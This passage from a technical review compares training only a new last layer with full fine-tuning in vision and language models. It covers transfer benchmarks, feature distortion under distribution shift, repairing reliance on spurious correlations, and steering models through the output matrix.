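| Satellite and medical images (4) | 65.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 73% |
| Counting, position, angle and distance (8) | 43.6% | 38.6% | 51.1% | −67% |
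| All 19 | 42.1% | 57.1% | 65.6% | 64% |

The fraction is negative because, on average across those eight tasks, training a ResNet-50 from scratch on 1,000 labelled images worked better than retraining the last layer of the downloaded model. Zhai's group concluded that nobody would choose a linear head in practice unless their infrastructure required it.

These fractions depend heavily on how well the baseline is tuned. When Zhai and colleagues searched much more widely over training settings, the networks trained from scratch rose from 42.1% to 59.2%, above the heads' 57.1%. They didn't run an equally wide search for the heads, so the comparison slightly favors the networks trained from scratch. Even so, the heads stay well ahead on everyday photographs (66% against 49%) and slightly ahead on satellite and medical images (78% against 75%), but they fall much further behind on the third group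 (39% against 60%).

More labels also favour training the whole network. With the full training sets, which range from about 2,000 to more than 660,000 images, the heads average 73.6%, networks trained from scratch 75.4% and fine-tuned networks 89.7%. Extra labels can only bring a head closer to the best linear use of its 2,048 fixed features, while a network that can still change its features keeps improving.

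VTAB's results date from 2019, and a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs is a weak source of features today. In aircraft recognition, full fine-tuning took Li's ResNet-50 to 83.5%, while a linear head on the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3 scored 84.7% in Odonnat and colleagues' tests. A user who retrains only the last layer of a newer model can therefore get about as much accuracy as full fine-tuning gave with the older one, at least on this kind of task. Odonnat and colleagues' aircraft results don't include full fine-tuning of DINOv3, so they don't show how much accuracy it would add.

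### What predicts success

Visual similarity to the pretraining images helps, but the VTAB results suggest that a better predictor of performance is whether the distinction the target task needs was also useful for the source task.

Among the seven tasks with everyday photographs, nearly all the lost performance comes from one, which is to read digits from pictures of house numbers. ImageNet's classes are kinds of object, and a network can learn them all without learning to tell a 3 from an 8. With 1,000 labels, the head reaches 50.5% on the digits, training from scratch reaches 59.3% and fine-tuning reaches 86.3%. Across the other six tasks, which cover objects, textures, flowers, pets and scenes, the recovery fraction is 97%.

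Position is an even clearer example. In one task, the network has to classify which of 16 vertical strips contains a simple white shape on a black background. Training from scratch gets 87.9%, but a new last layer on ImageNet features gets only 42.7%. An ImageNet classifier should recognize a dog anywhere in the image, so its training favors features that ignore position. ResNet-50's design also makes position harder to recover, because it averages the features over the whole image just before the last layer.

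Zhai and colleagues also tested autoencoders, whose source task is to compress an image and then redraw it. Heads on autoencoder features score 60% to 67% on the position task, well above the 42.7% for ImageNet features. To redraw a shape in the right place, a network has to retain information about where the shape was. Autoencoder features are poor overall, though, with heads averaging 28% to 30% across the 19 tasks.

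A head on ImageNet features does well, however, on at least one spatial task in the same group, judging the distance to the nearest vehicle from a photograph taken in a car. Training from scratch scores 36.9% and fine-tuning scores 75.3%. The head scores 67.7%, which recovers 80% of the difference. Perhaps features for recognising cars already reflect how large and detailed a nearby car looks.

The source task also affects how easily a linear head can use the information that survives. A ResNet-50 trained to predict the rotation of ImageNet pictures averages 59.5% on VTAB after fine-tuning, about 6 points less than one trained on labels. With linear heads, the gap grows to 10 points (46.8% against 57.1%). The linear head recovers 27% of fine-tuning's gain over training from scratch on the rotation network, and 64% on the labelled one. Zhai and colleagues take such results to mean that self-supervised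 networks of the time had learned useful features in a form that a linear head could not separate.

That weakness has since shrunk. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a model they trained without labels, aiming for features that work while frozen. They report that a linear head on the 7-billion-weight version identifies 88.4% of ImageNet test images correctly. On iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal species, it reaches 89.8%, higher than any other frozen model in their comparison. The ImageNet figure isn't a clean test of transfer, because the pretraining data included ImageNet's pictures without their labels.

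They also tested the ImageNet head, without refitting it, on pictures of the same kinds of object in other styles or settings. It scored 91.1% on artistic renditions, 71.3% on sketches and 79.0% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. DINOv2 scored 81.1%, 65.4% and 66.4%. So better frozen features can help a head stay accurate under a distribution shift that its training examples didn't cover.

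A comparison of DINOv3 with PEcore, a model trained to match pictures to text, shows again that the result depends on the task. With a linear head, PEcore scores 89.3% on ImageNet, slightly more than DINOv3. But when Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear heads to estimate the distance to every part of an indoor scene, the typical error was 0.31 metres with DINOv3's features and 0.59 metres with PEcore's. Captions rarely mention distance, which may partly explain the gap. DINOv3's developers had also added a training stage to stop the features of individual patches from degrading during long training. The two models differ in size and data too, but Web-DINO, another 7-billion-weight model trained without labels, had an error of 0.47 metres, so size can't be the whole explanation.

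### Attaching the head somewhere else

A 24-layer network with eight points to try inside every layer has 192 places to attach the head. Odonnat and colleagues compared the best of them with the usual one, the output of the final layer.

For DINOv3 with 307 million weights, moving the head from its usual place to the best one adds nothing on flowers, 4.1 points on aircraft, 7.0 on quick drawings and 4.9 on cell images. Accuracy on cell images nearly doubles, but only to 10%. The score on quick drawings rises to 68.0%, almost the same as the 68.2% from a DINOv3 more than 20 times as large with the head in the usual place.

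Across the 18 tasks, the gain from moving the head has a rank correlation of 0.87 with what Odonnat and colleagues call transfer difficulty, which is the average error of the usual heads. A task with a larger error has more room for improvement. A head that is already right 99.7% of the time, for example, can gain at most 0.3 points. Some correlation would therefore appear even if moving the head removed the same share of errors on every task, so the 0.87 may overstate how much more the choice of place matters as the target moves away from the pretraining data.

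The pattern is different when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. For the same DINOv3 model, the best place removes 18% of the errors on quick drawings, 5% on infographics and 5% on cell images. The largest share, 32%, is on satellite images, one of the easiest tasks in the set. This is compatible with an effect of distance, since satellite images look quite unlike everyday photographs, but it doesn't fit a simple rule that harder tasks gain more.

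The study also somewhat overstates the gains, because it picks the best place using the test images. On a texture task with 1,880 test images, the gain of 1.5 points is only 28 images, and much of that could be luck from picking the best of 192 attempts. Luck can't explain the 7-point gain on quick drawings, which had 34,500 test images.

Two further experiments give better evidence that the last layers are the ones that fit new data badly. In one, Odonnat and colleagues trained heads on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on copies with five kinds of damage, such as snow or blur, at three levels of severity. The best layer to attach the head to moved earlier as the damage got worse. More room for improvement on damaged pictures would explain a larger gain but not this shift.

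The other experiment measured the accuracy of heads attached at successive layers of the 86-million-weight ViT, before and after full fine-tuning. When the target images differed a lot from the pretraining images, accuracy before fine-tuning rose through the early layers, peaked somewhere in the middle and then declined. After fine-tuning, it rose all the way to the last layer. Fine-tuning had apparently adapted the later layers to the new task.

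When a linear head works better on an earlier layer, as in Li's ResNet-50, the later layers must have either discarded useful information or left it hard for a linear head to use. In the speckle-noise task, moving the head to an earlier layer raises accuracy from 60.1% to 70.6%, which closes a bit over a third of the gap to full fine-tuning. The rest of the gap remains wherever the user attaches the head.

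A user who wants to try this doesn't have to search every layer. The most promising place is usually inside a block near the end of each layer. This block expands the features (from 1,024 to 4,096 in the 307-million-weight ViT), applies a nonlinear function to them and then shrinks them back. The best place was just after the nonlinear function in 65% of the 270 combinations of model and task. The larger number of features there doesn't seem to be the reason, because the equally numerous features just before the function did slightly worse than the ordinary output.

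Always using the final layer's expanded features captures 42% of the possible gain on average. Searching over layers for the best expanded features captures 78%, but searching over layers using only the ordinary output captures 32%. Always using the final layer's expanded features improved the score in 64% of combinations, but it lowered the average for the 86-million-weight ViT from 61.8% to 55.2%. Comparing a few places in the network on labelled examples set aside for testing them is safer, and it takes little extra compute because one pass through the network produces all of the features.

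Newer models gain less. The best place removes an average of 15.7% of errors for the supervised ViT family and 7.6% for DINOv3, which saw about 15 times as many image tokens in pretraining. The families differ in many other ways, so the amount of pretraining may not be the cause.

### When "frozen" does not mean a new last layer

Some of the most impressive results with frozen networks come from adding a trained component much larger than a last layer. One example is semantic segmentation, which labels every part of a picture by what it shows. It is usually scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories, with 100 as a perfect match. On ADE20k, a benchmark with 150 categories, Siméoni and colleagues got 55.9 with a linear head on the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3. They got 63.0 with a much more elaborate decoder on the same frozen network, which equalled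 the best result from a fully fine-tuned system.

A linear head for 150 categories on 4,096 features has about 614,000 weights. The decoder has 927 million, roughly 1,500 times as many, which is more than most of the image networks in Odonnat and colleagues' study have. It also learned from about 240,000 additional labelled images and worked at a higher resolution. The seven-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much information the features contain that a linear head can't use. The headline object detection result with a frozen DINOv3 also relies on a large decoder, with 100 million weights.

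These scores show that a user can match specialised systems without changing a released model, if they train a large network on top of it. The scores don't give a recovery fraction either, because the fully fine-tuned system that reached 63.0 was a different network, and Siméoni and colleagues didn't fine-tune DINOv3 itself for segmentation.

### Medical images

Medical scans are a practical test of a new use because a developer who trained a model on web pictures may never have considered them. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) used 816,183 chest X-rays from seven collections in four countries. The networks they tested had to detect findings such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and none had been pretrained on medical images.

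Linear heads on the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3 did worse than fully fine-tuned networks about one-eightieth its size (86 to 89 million weights). This comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between the two, but it doesn't give a recovery fraction, because the head and the fine-tuning were applied to different networks. Measuring how much the head missed would require fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model too, which would take far more compute.

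VTAB has two medical tasks on which the comparison uses a single network, and the results differ greatly between them. In detecting cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, a new last layer on ImageNet features scored 81.1% with 1,000 labels. Fine-tuning scored 79.7% and training from scratch 73.5%, so the recovery fraction exceeds 100%. Starting from the downloaded weights no longer helped with all 294,912 training images and a wide search over settings, when a network trained from scratch reached 91.2% and the fine-tuned one 87.3%.

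The other task is to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Several of the weakest networks in the study scored exactly 73.6%, almost certainly because they gave every image the most common grade. With 1,000 labels, the head scored 65.1% and the fine-tuned network 72.6%. Both scores are below that 73.6% baseline, so a recovery fraction computed from them would be meaningless. With all 46,032 training images, the head reached 76.0% and fine-tuning 79.3%, so the head recovered 42% of fine-tuning's gain over the baseline. Training from scratch did slightly better than the head, at 76.8%.

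Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is so common. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the finding is. Their best fully fine-tuned networks scored 82.3% to 90.5% on the six adult collections.

Their results also suggest that the size of the thing to be found matters. When they fine-tuned networks on images 512 pixels wide instead of 224, the scores for small, localised lesions and for findings with subtle edges improved most. Those for large structures barely changed. Resolution even affected which download was the better choice. At 224 pixels DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2, but at 512 it was ahead on five of the six adult collections with the same ViT design. (On children's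 X-rays, neither DINOv3 nor the higher resolution brought a significant benefit.)

These were fully fine-tuned networks, but a user with frozen features faces the same problem and has fewer ways to address it. No head can restore detail that the user removed by shrinking the image. Averaging the features over patches, as Odonnat and colleagues do, can also make small lesions harder to detect. A network that divides images into patches 16 pixels wide turns a 512-pixel scan into 1,024 patches. If a lesion changes the features of only one patch, the average moves by about a thousandth of that change, and the head has to distinguish this from ordinary differences between patients.

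## When does a new last layer do better than retraining the whole model?

A new last layer can beat full fine-tuning when the model is tested on data unlike the examples used to adapt it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They adapted pretrained image networks to six labelled data sets, once by training only a new linear last layer and once by full fine-tuning, and tested both versions on ten other data sets that show the same categories under different conditions.

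Training a new last layer gave higher average accuracy than full fine-tuning on the ten shifted data sets, 66.2% compared with 59.3%. Full fine-tuning did better on new images from the same source as the training examples, averaging 85.1% compared with 82.9%.

| Adapted on | Tested on | Full fine-tuning | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |
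| ImageNet | Artistic renditions | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | Photographs that fool classifiers | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet | Sketches | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 17 kinds of animal | Other species of the same kinds | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photograph collection | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| 30 broad categories, such as fruit | Other members of the same categories | 60.7% | 63.2% |
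| ImageNet | A close replica of ImageNet | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | A close replica of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% |

The average lead of 7 points comes mostly from the top three rows. Over the other seven, the head leads by only 1.2 points on average. It loses on both replicas, where there is hardly any shift. The sketch result involves no trade-off between familiar and shifted data, because the head did better on new sketches too (89.4% against 84.5%). Kumar's group suggest that the small training set of about 20,000 images may explain this.

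### How fine-tuning distorts features

Full fine-tuning normally starts with pretrained layers and a randomly initialized head, so the network's first answers are mostly wrong. Training adjusts every layer to reduce these errors, so the features adapt to a head that is itself still wrong. They also adapt only to reduce errors on the training examples. By the end, the head suits the altered features of those examples, but the features of other inputs have changed less.

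A numerical example with two inputs and one feature shows this. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it already equals the right answer. The head multiplies this feature by v. x₂ is 0 in every training example.

A user who freezes the feature finds v = 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Suppose instead that full fine-tuning starts at v = 2. The network predicts 2x₁ where it should predict x₁, so training lowers both v and b₁. It never touches b₂, which has no effect on the error while x₂ is 0. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of 3, and training ends when vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives b₁ ≈ 0.55 and v ≈ 1.82, so the network now computes

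x₁ + 1.82x₂

This fits the training data perfectly, but the part that depends on x₂ is 82% too large. Starting from v = 0 gives x₁ + 0.79x₂, where the x₂ term is too small. Stopping early doesn't help in either case, because the error on x₂ depends on v, and v never reaches 1 during training.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with many inputs and features, when the training examples don't cover every direction of the input space. If the pretrained features are good enough, the error of full fine-tuning on shifted data stays above a positive bound throughout training. As the features approach perfection, the head's error becomes negligible by comparison. On familiar data, full fine-tuning does better when the features are imperfect, because it can correct them to fit the training data and training only a head can't.

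They checked the theory on real networks in two ways. First, they chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted test images, and full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the head. Second, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of the animal pictures. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar species and 0.0167 for the others. The features of familiar species moved farther, as predicted, but only by 13%, whereas in the linear theory features don't change at all in directions the training data doesn't cover. This distortion may therefore be only part of the reason for full fine-tuning's lower accuracy.

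### Fitting the head first

In the small example, a user who fits the head first starts fine-tuning at v = 1, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar's group tried the same order on real networks, fitting a linear head on frozen features and then fine-tuning the whole model. Accuracy averaged 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone. On the animal pictures, this changed the features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

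Their proof that this works covers only perfect features, for which a head alone would be enough. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study the harder case in which the target task needs a feature the pretrained network lacks. The best head on the existing features then weights them wrongly, because it uses them to make up for the missing one. Once fine-tuning starts learning the missing feature, those weights must change again, and the resulting errors distort the existing features after all.

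Boursier and Flammarion simulated this with 20 known features, one missing feature and 4,000 examples. Training only a new head could not reduce the error below a certain level. Fitting the head first worked well for a while, but then the test error rose, and the features ended up about as distorted as under ordinary fine-tuning. Training the inner layers much more slowly than the head preserved the known features almost perfectly and still learned the missing one, though it took many more passes over the data. Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on familiar validation images to decide when to stop training, which may have prevented the later rise in test error.

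### Tests on newer models

The most direct recent comparison is in *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026), although the study's purpose was to test how well vision models recognise objects in unusual combinations, such as a toaster next to a car. The researchers trained the 86-million-weight DINOv3 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to list which of 80 kinds of object each picture contains. They trained only a new linear head in one version and fine-tuned the whole model in the other. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of reported objects that are in the picture with the share of objects in the picture that the model reports.

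| Test images | New head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 74.6 | 81.9 |
| Objects365 photographs, usual company | 49.6 | 43.9 |
| Objects365 photographs, unusual company | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Synthetic scenes, usual company | 63.5 | 89.7 |
| Synthetic scenes, unusual company | 39.6 | 67.5 |

On Objects365, a separate photograph collection, the table shows the pattern from 2022. Full fine-tuning wins by 7 points on familiar data, and the head wins by 2 to 6 points on the shifted photographs. The head was also ahead on Objects365 under three other training recipes. But on the synthetic scenes full fine-tuning leads by 26 to 28 points, so a change in the test images is not enough to make the head the better choice. (F1 here also depends on a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, so the Objects365 result could partly reflect how confident the two versions are.)

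Other recent studies confirm that full fine-tuning can damage a good network, but they don't show that a linear head would do better. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), a fully fine-tuned SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text, scored 82.8% on ImageNet and averaged 60.5% on four shifted versions of it. Averaging its weights with the original model's raised these scores to 84.8% and 72.8%. The large gain on shifted images suggests that fine-tuning had overwritten something useful. Siméoni and colleagues got 89.1% on ImageNet with a linear head on a frozen SigLIP 2, but they used a much larger version, so the scores aren't comparable.

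Retraining the whole model can do more damage when labels are scarce. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) tests models for finding manipulated regions in images, using only 5,123 training pictures. Full fine-tuning of the two smaller DINOv3 networks was unstable and reached average F1 scores of 0.22 and 0.11 out of 1. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning overwrote pretrained features that low-rank adaptation preserved.

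A head that stays stable when labels are scarce is still of little use if its features suit the task badly. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test of recognising infrastructure in satellite data, reports that linear heads lost 5% to 18% of their F1 score when the labels were cut to 30%, while fine-tuned models lost 27%, but the heads' scores were already low before the cut.

### When the network relies on the background

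Retraining the last layer can also repair a network that has learned to rely on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 95% show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so a network can score well by using mostly the background. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies least accurately.

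Kirichenko and colleagues first checked whether such a network learns anything about the birds. A ResNet-50 fully trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any mismatched birds. The features therefore contained what the network needed to recognise the birds, but the head had put too much weight on the background.

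Their repair, *deep feature reweighting*, keeps the trained network frozen and discards the head. It then takes held-out images labelled by group, keeps all of the smallest group and randomly discards images from the others until every group is the same size. In this balanced set the background no longer predicts the bird. The user fits a new logistic regression to it, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Kirichenko's group repeated this on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the heads. They also applied the method to hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), logical relations between sentences (MultiNLI) and toxic online comments (CivilComments):

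| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut works. A user whose future data match the training data would do better to keep the old last layer.

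Retraining the whole network on a balanced subset of the training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on CelebA and 68.9% on MultiNLI, all lower than with the new head. A balanced subset is small because each group can have only as many examples as the rarest one, and a small set is better suited to fitting a head than a whole network. Group DRO, a stronger competitor, trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever groups it is getting wrong. It was slightly behind the new head on Waterbirds and CivilComments, slightly ahead on CelebA and 3 points ahead on MultiNLI, but it needs group labels for the entire training set. The new head roughly matches the best method of training the whole network and uses much less compute.

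### Why the repair works

Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) that a new last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data. This is harder to understand than a gain from balanced data, and Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, set out to explain it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

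Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse. In a collapsed class, the majority group would dominate the class mean and so bias the original head. Held-out images would not have collapsed, so fitting a head to them might give a fairer boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

The measurements did not support either step. Collapse on the training data levelled off after the first few epochs and was still far from complete after more than three times the usual training. The new last layers had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also correlated only weakly with accuracy on that group, at about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

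Hill's group then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the new head, while keeping the amount of data fixed. The new head clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and lowered it when they were less balanced. With data quantity and balance controlled, the worst-group accuracies of new heads and fully trained networks had a correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments. The correlation was weaker on CelebA (about 0.75) and MultiNLI (about 0.80), and on MultiNLI perfect balance lowered worst-group accuracy.

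Methods that seem to work without group labels turn out to improve the balance indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the right answer and γ is a setting that the user picks. (It also adjusts for class size.) With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Minority examples tend to be the ones that the original network gets wrong, so their share of the total weight rises. LaBonte's earlier result has a similar explanation. On Waterbirds the held-out images came from a validation set that was better balanced than the training set, and on two other tasks the original network was a weak baseline because its training had balanced the classes in a harmful way.

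Giving extra weight to a rarer class can harm a network when all of it is trained, which is a reason to retrain only the head. On CelebA, training the whole network with extra weight on the rarer hair colour led to very poor worst-group accuracy. Fitting a class-balanced head on the same network raised that accuracy to about the level of the best fully trained network. Hill and colleagues attribute the poor result to the instability of training the whole network with such weights, which a linear fit on frozen features avoids.

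### Flaws that stay in the frozen features

These repairs depend on the network having learned the right features alongside the misleading ones, and nobody can fully explain when it does. Kirichenko and colleagues showed a case where it doesn't by putting a handwritten 0 or 1 above photographs of cars and trucks, with the digit matching the vehicle in every training image. The network learned so little about the vehicles that a new last layer could not classify them well, even when it was trained on balanced data. When the digit matched in 99% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy.

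A new last layer also often fixes a problem only partly. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

Even a current model, DINOv3 with a standard head, scored 23.9 points lower on Gairola and colleagues' synthetic scenes when objects appeared in unusual contexts. The gap grew from 10.8 points for an object alone against an unusual background to 37.2 points with four unusual neighbours. Poor image quality probably doesn't explain this. In an early version of the test, people recognised the main object 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% of the time when it was among objects that never appear with it in COCO. A fully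 fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98% to 67% between the same conditions.

Gairola's group tried to correct the head by pasting cut-out objects into its training images, which breaks up the usual combinations. Three versions of this reduced the gap to 9.2, 8.1 and 6.0 points, the last by deliberately choosing unlikely combinations. Full fine-tuning on ordinary images hardly helped, leaving a gap of 22.2 points, but full fine-tuning with the pasting method from the 8.1-point result eliminated the gap (−0.7). Both the head and the full network therefore needed the right training data, and the flaw disappeared completely only when the network could also change its features.

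The 6.0 points are the best result of three attempts, with one training run each, so a different set of examples might let a head do better. But the contrast with full fine-tuning suggests that the frozen features mix information about an object with information about its usual surroundings in a way that a linear head can't fully undo. The gap also didn't shrink with more pretraining data. In networks of the same size with standard heads, it was 19.3 points for the original DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. Within the DINOv3 family, it fell from 28.1 points in the smallest network tested to 19.8 in the largest.

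## What can a new output layer change in a language model?

The output layer of a language model is a linear head with one class for every token in the vocabulary. The features it receives at each position in a text are usually called the final *hidden state*, h. With w_v as the row of the output matrix W for token v, the model turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(w_u · h)

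It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

A user can replace this layer with a small head trained to classify or score whole texts, much as with image networks. A user can also keep one score per token but change the matrix, so that the model writes differently. There is much less evidence about this second approach.

### Classifying and scoring texts

As in vision, the final layer is often not the best place to attach a new head. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested features from every layer of several kinds of language model, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT. They used 32 tasks from MTEB, a public benchmark that includes classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2 to 16 points on average, and the best layer was often about halfway up. They argue that the last layers specialise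 in predicting the next token, while the middle layers have dropped much of the noise in the input but still carry information about the text as a whole. Odonnat and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which is near the bottom of that range.

Other changes can matter more than the choice of layer. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, compared several methods on the same frozen models. These are the average accuracies for Llama 3 8B on five classification tasks:

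| What the user trains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear head on the final layer | 60.3% |
| Linear head on the best single layer | 64.9% |
| Small nonlinear head on the final layer | 84.0% |
| Small network that combines all layers | 88.2% |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 90.4% |

The nonlinear head added 24 points, whereas a nonlinear head added almost nothing in Li and colleagues' tests on images. The final hidden state seems to hold a lot of information that the linear head missed, but some of this gap probably comes from how the heads were fitted. MTEB's usual procedure fits its linear classifier to only a small sample per class. A learned weighted sum of all the layers also scored only 57.6%, less than the 60.3% from the final layer alone, even though it could have put all its weight on the final layer. A well-fitted linear head could therefore probably score higher than 60.3%.

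LoRA's lead comes entirely from one task, sorting messages by emotion, where it scored 92.0% against 73.4% for the network that combines all layers. On the other four tasks the frozen model did slightly better. It may have done worse on emotion partly because its features were averaged over all tokens. When Ulanovski's group gave their network each token's features separately, accuracy on that task rose from 69.6% to 89.7% for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model.

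### Why generation is different

A new head does not change the hidden states that the frozen layers compute for a given text. But a language model, unlike a classifier, adds each word it generates to its own input, so if the new head picks a different word, the frozen layers compute different hidden states from then on.

Suppose a model starts 10% of its answers to maths problems with "To", as in "To find the total cost". It gets 60% of the problems right after that opening and 40% after any other, so overall accuracy is 42%. A new output layer that adds 2 to the score of "To" at the first position multiplies the odds of that opening by e², or about 7.4. This raises the opening's probability to 45% and overall accuracy to 49%. The model gets no better at continuing from any opening, so changing the first word alone cannot raise accuracy above 60%.

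Something very similar happens in a real model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, added a single trainable vector s to the output of the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and froze everything else. They trained the vector by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Because W(h + s) = Wh + Ws, the vector adds roughly the same amount to a given token's score at every position. (Only roughly, because the model rescales the hidden state just before the output matrix.)

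On six maths benchmarks, this one vector closed over half of the gap between the original model and full training. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the same method closed only a modest part of the gap, and the favoured opening was "Step". The benefit seems to depend on whether a model already has a much better way of answering that it seldom uses. Vectors at every layer can do more. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that they matched full reinforcement learning on standard maths benchmarks. But these vectors change the inner features, so a new output layer can't copy their effect.

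### From steering style to following instructions

Early work on changing the output matrix aimed to control tone. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replaced each row w_v with w_v + εMw_v, where M is a learned square matrix and ε sets the strength of the change. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million weights, M has about 590,000 numbers. Training M on comments labelled for toxicity cut the measured probability of toxic continuations from 52% to 13%. In a separate test, the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50% to 90%. Fluency fell somewhat in the toxicity test, where perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another language model, rose from 25 to 37.

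Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, asked how little it takes to make a pretrained model answer requests instead of merely continuing the text. They wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the resulting probabilities into those of Llama 2 7B at each step:

- The probability of ending the response rises steadily with its length.
- Fifteen tokens become more or less likely by fixed amounts. For example, "I" and "We" become less likely, because the pretrained model often used them to start a mistaken refusal.
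- Tokens that the response has already used become less likely.

They compared the rule-based version's responses with those of a version of the model fully fine-tuned on 1,030 instruction-response pairs. An automated judge preferred the rule-based version's response 24.4% of the time and the unmodified model's 2.4% of the time. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Removing the rule about ending lowered the rule-based version's win rate to 10.4%, and removing either of the other two rules lowered it to 14% or 16%.

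A win rate of 24.4% is still poor, and Hewitt's group considered only one of the three sample responses they printed to be really good. The rules are also not exactly equivalent to a new linear head. Adding a constant to each token's score can reproduce the second rule exactly, but the other two depend on the response's length and the words it has already used. A linear head could follow those two rules only if the hidden state represents that information in a suitable form.

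A further measurement helps explain why such crude rules work at all. The pretrained model assigned a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a response written for a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did (77.4%). It could already match responses to instructions, but some other kind of text was usually more likely than either response. (Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions and responses, which would make this less surprising.)

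### Training only the output matrix

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They took base models, which have had only pretraining, and froze every layer except the output matrix. They trained this matrix on about 3,100 questions to imitate the developer's chat version of the same model, by minimising the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 other school-level maths problems. The recovery fraction uses the base model as its baseline and the chat version in place of full fine-tuning.

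| Model | Base | New output matrix | Chat version | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

The new matrix did better on tasks that depend less on calculation. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, it recovered 67% to 94% of the gain in answers that were both truthful and informative. The two Llama base models gave maximally harmful answers to 66% and 80% of a set of harmful requests, and with the new matrix they gave none. (Each of these tests had only 100 questions.)

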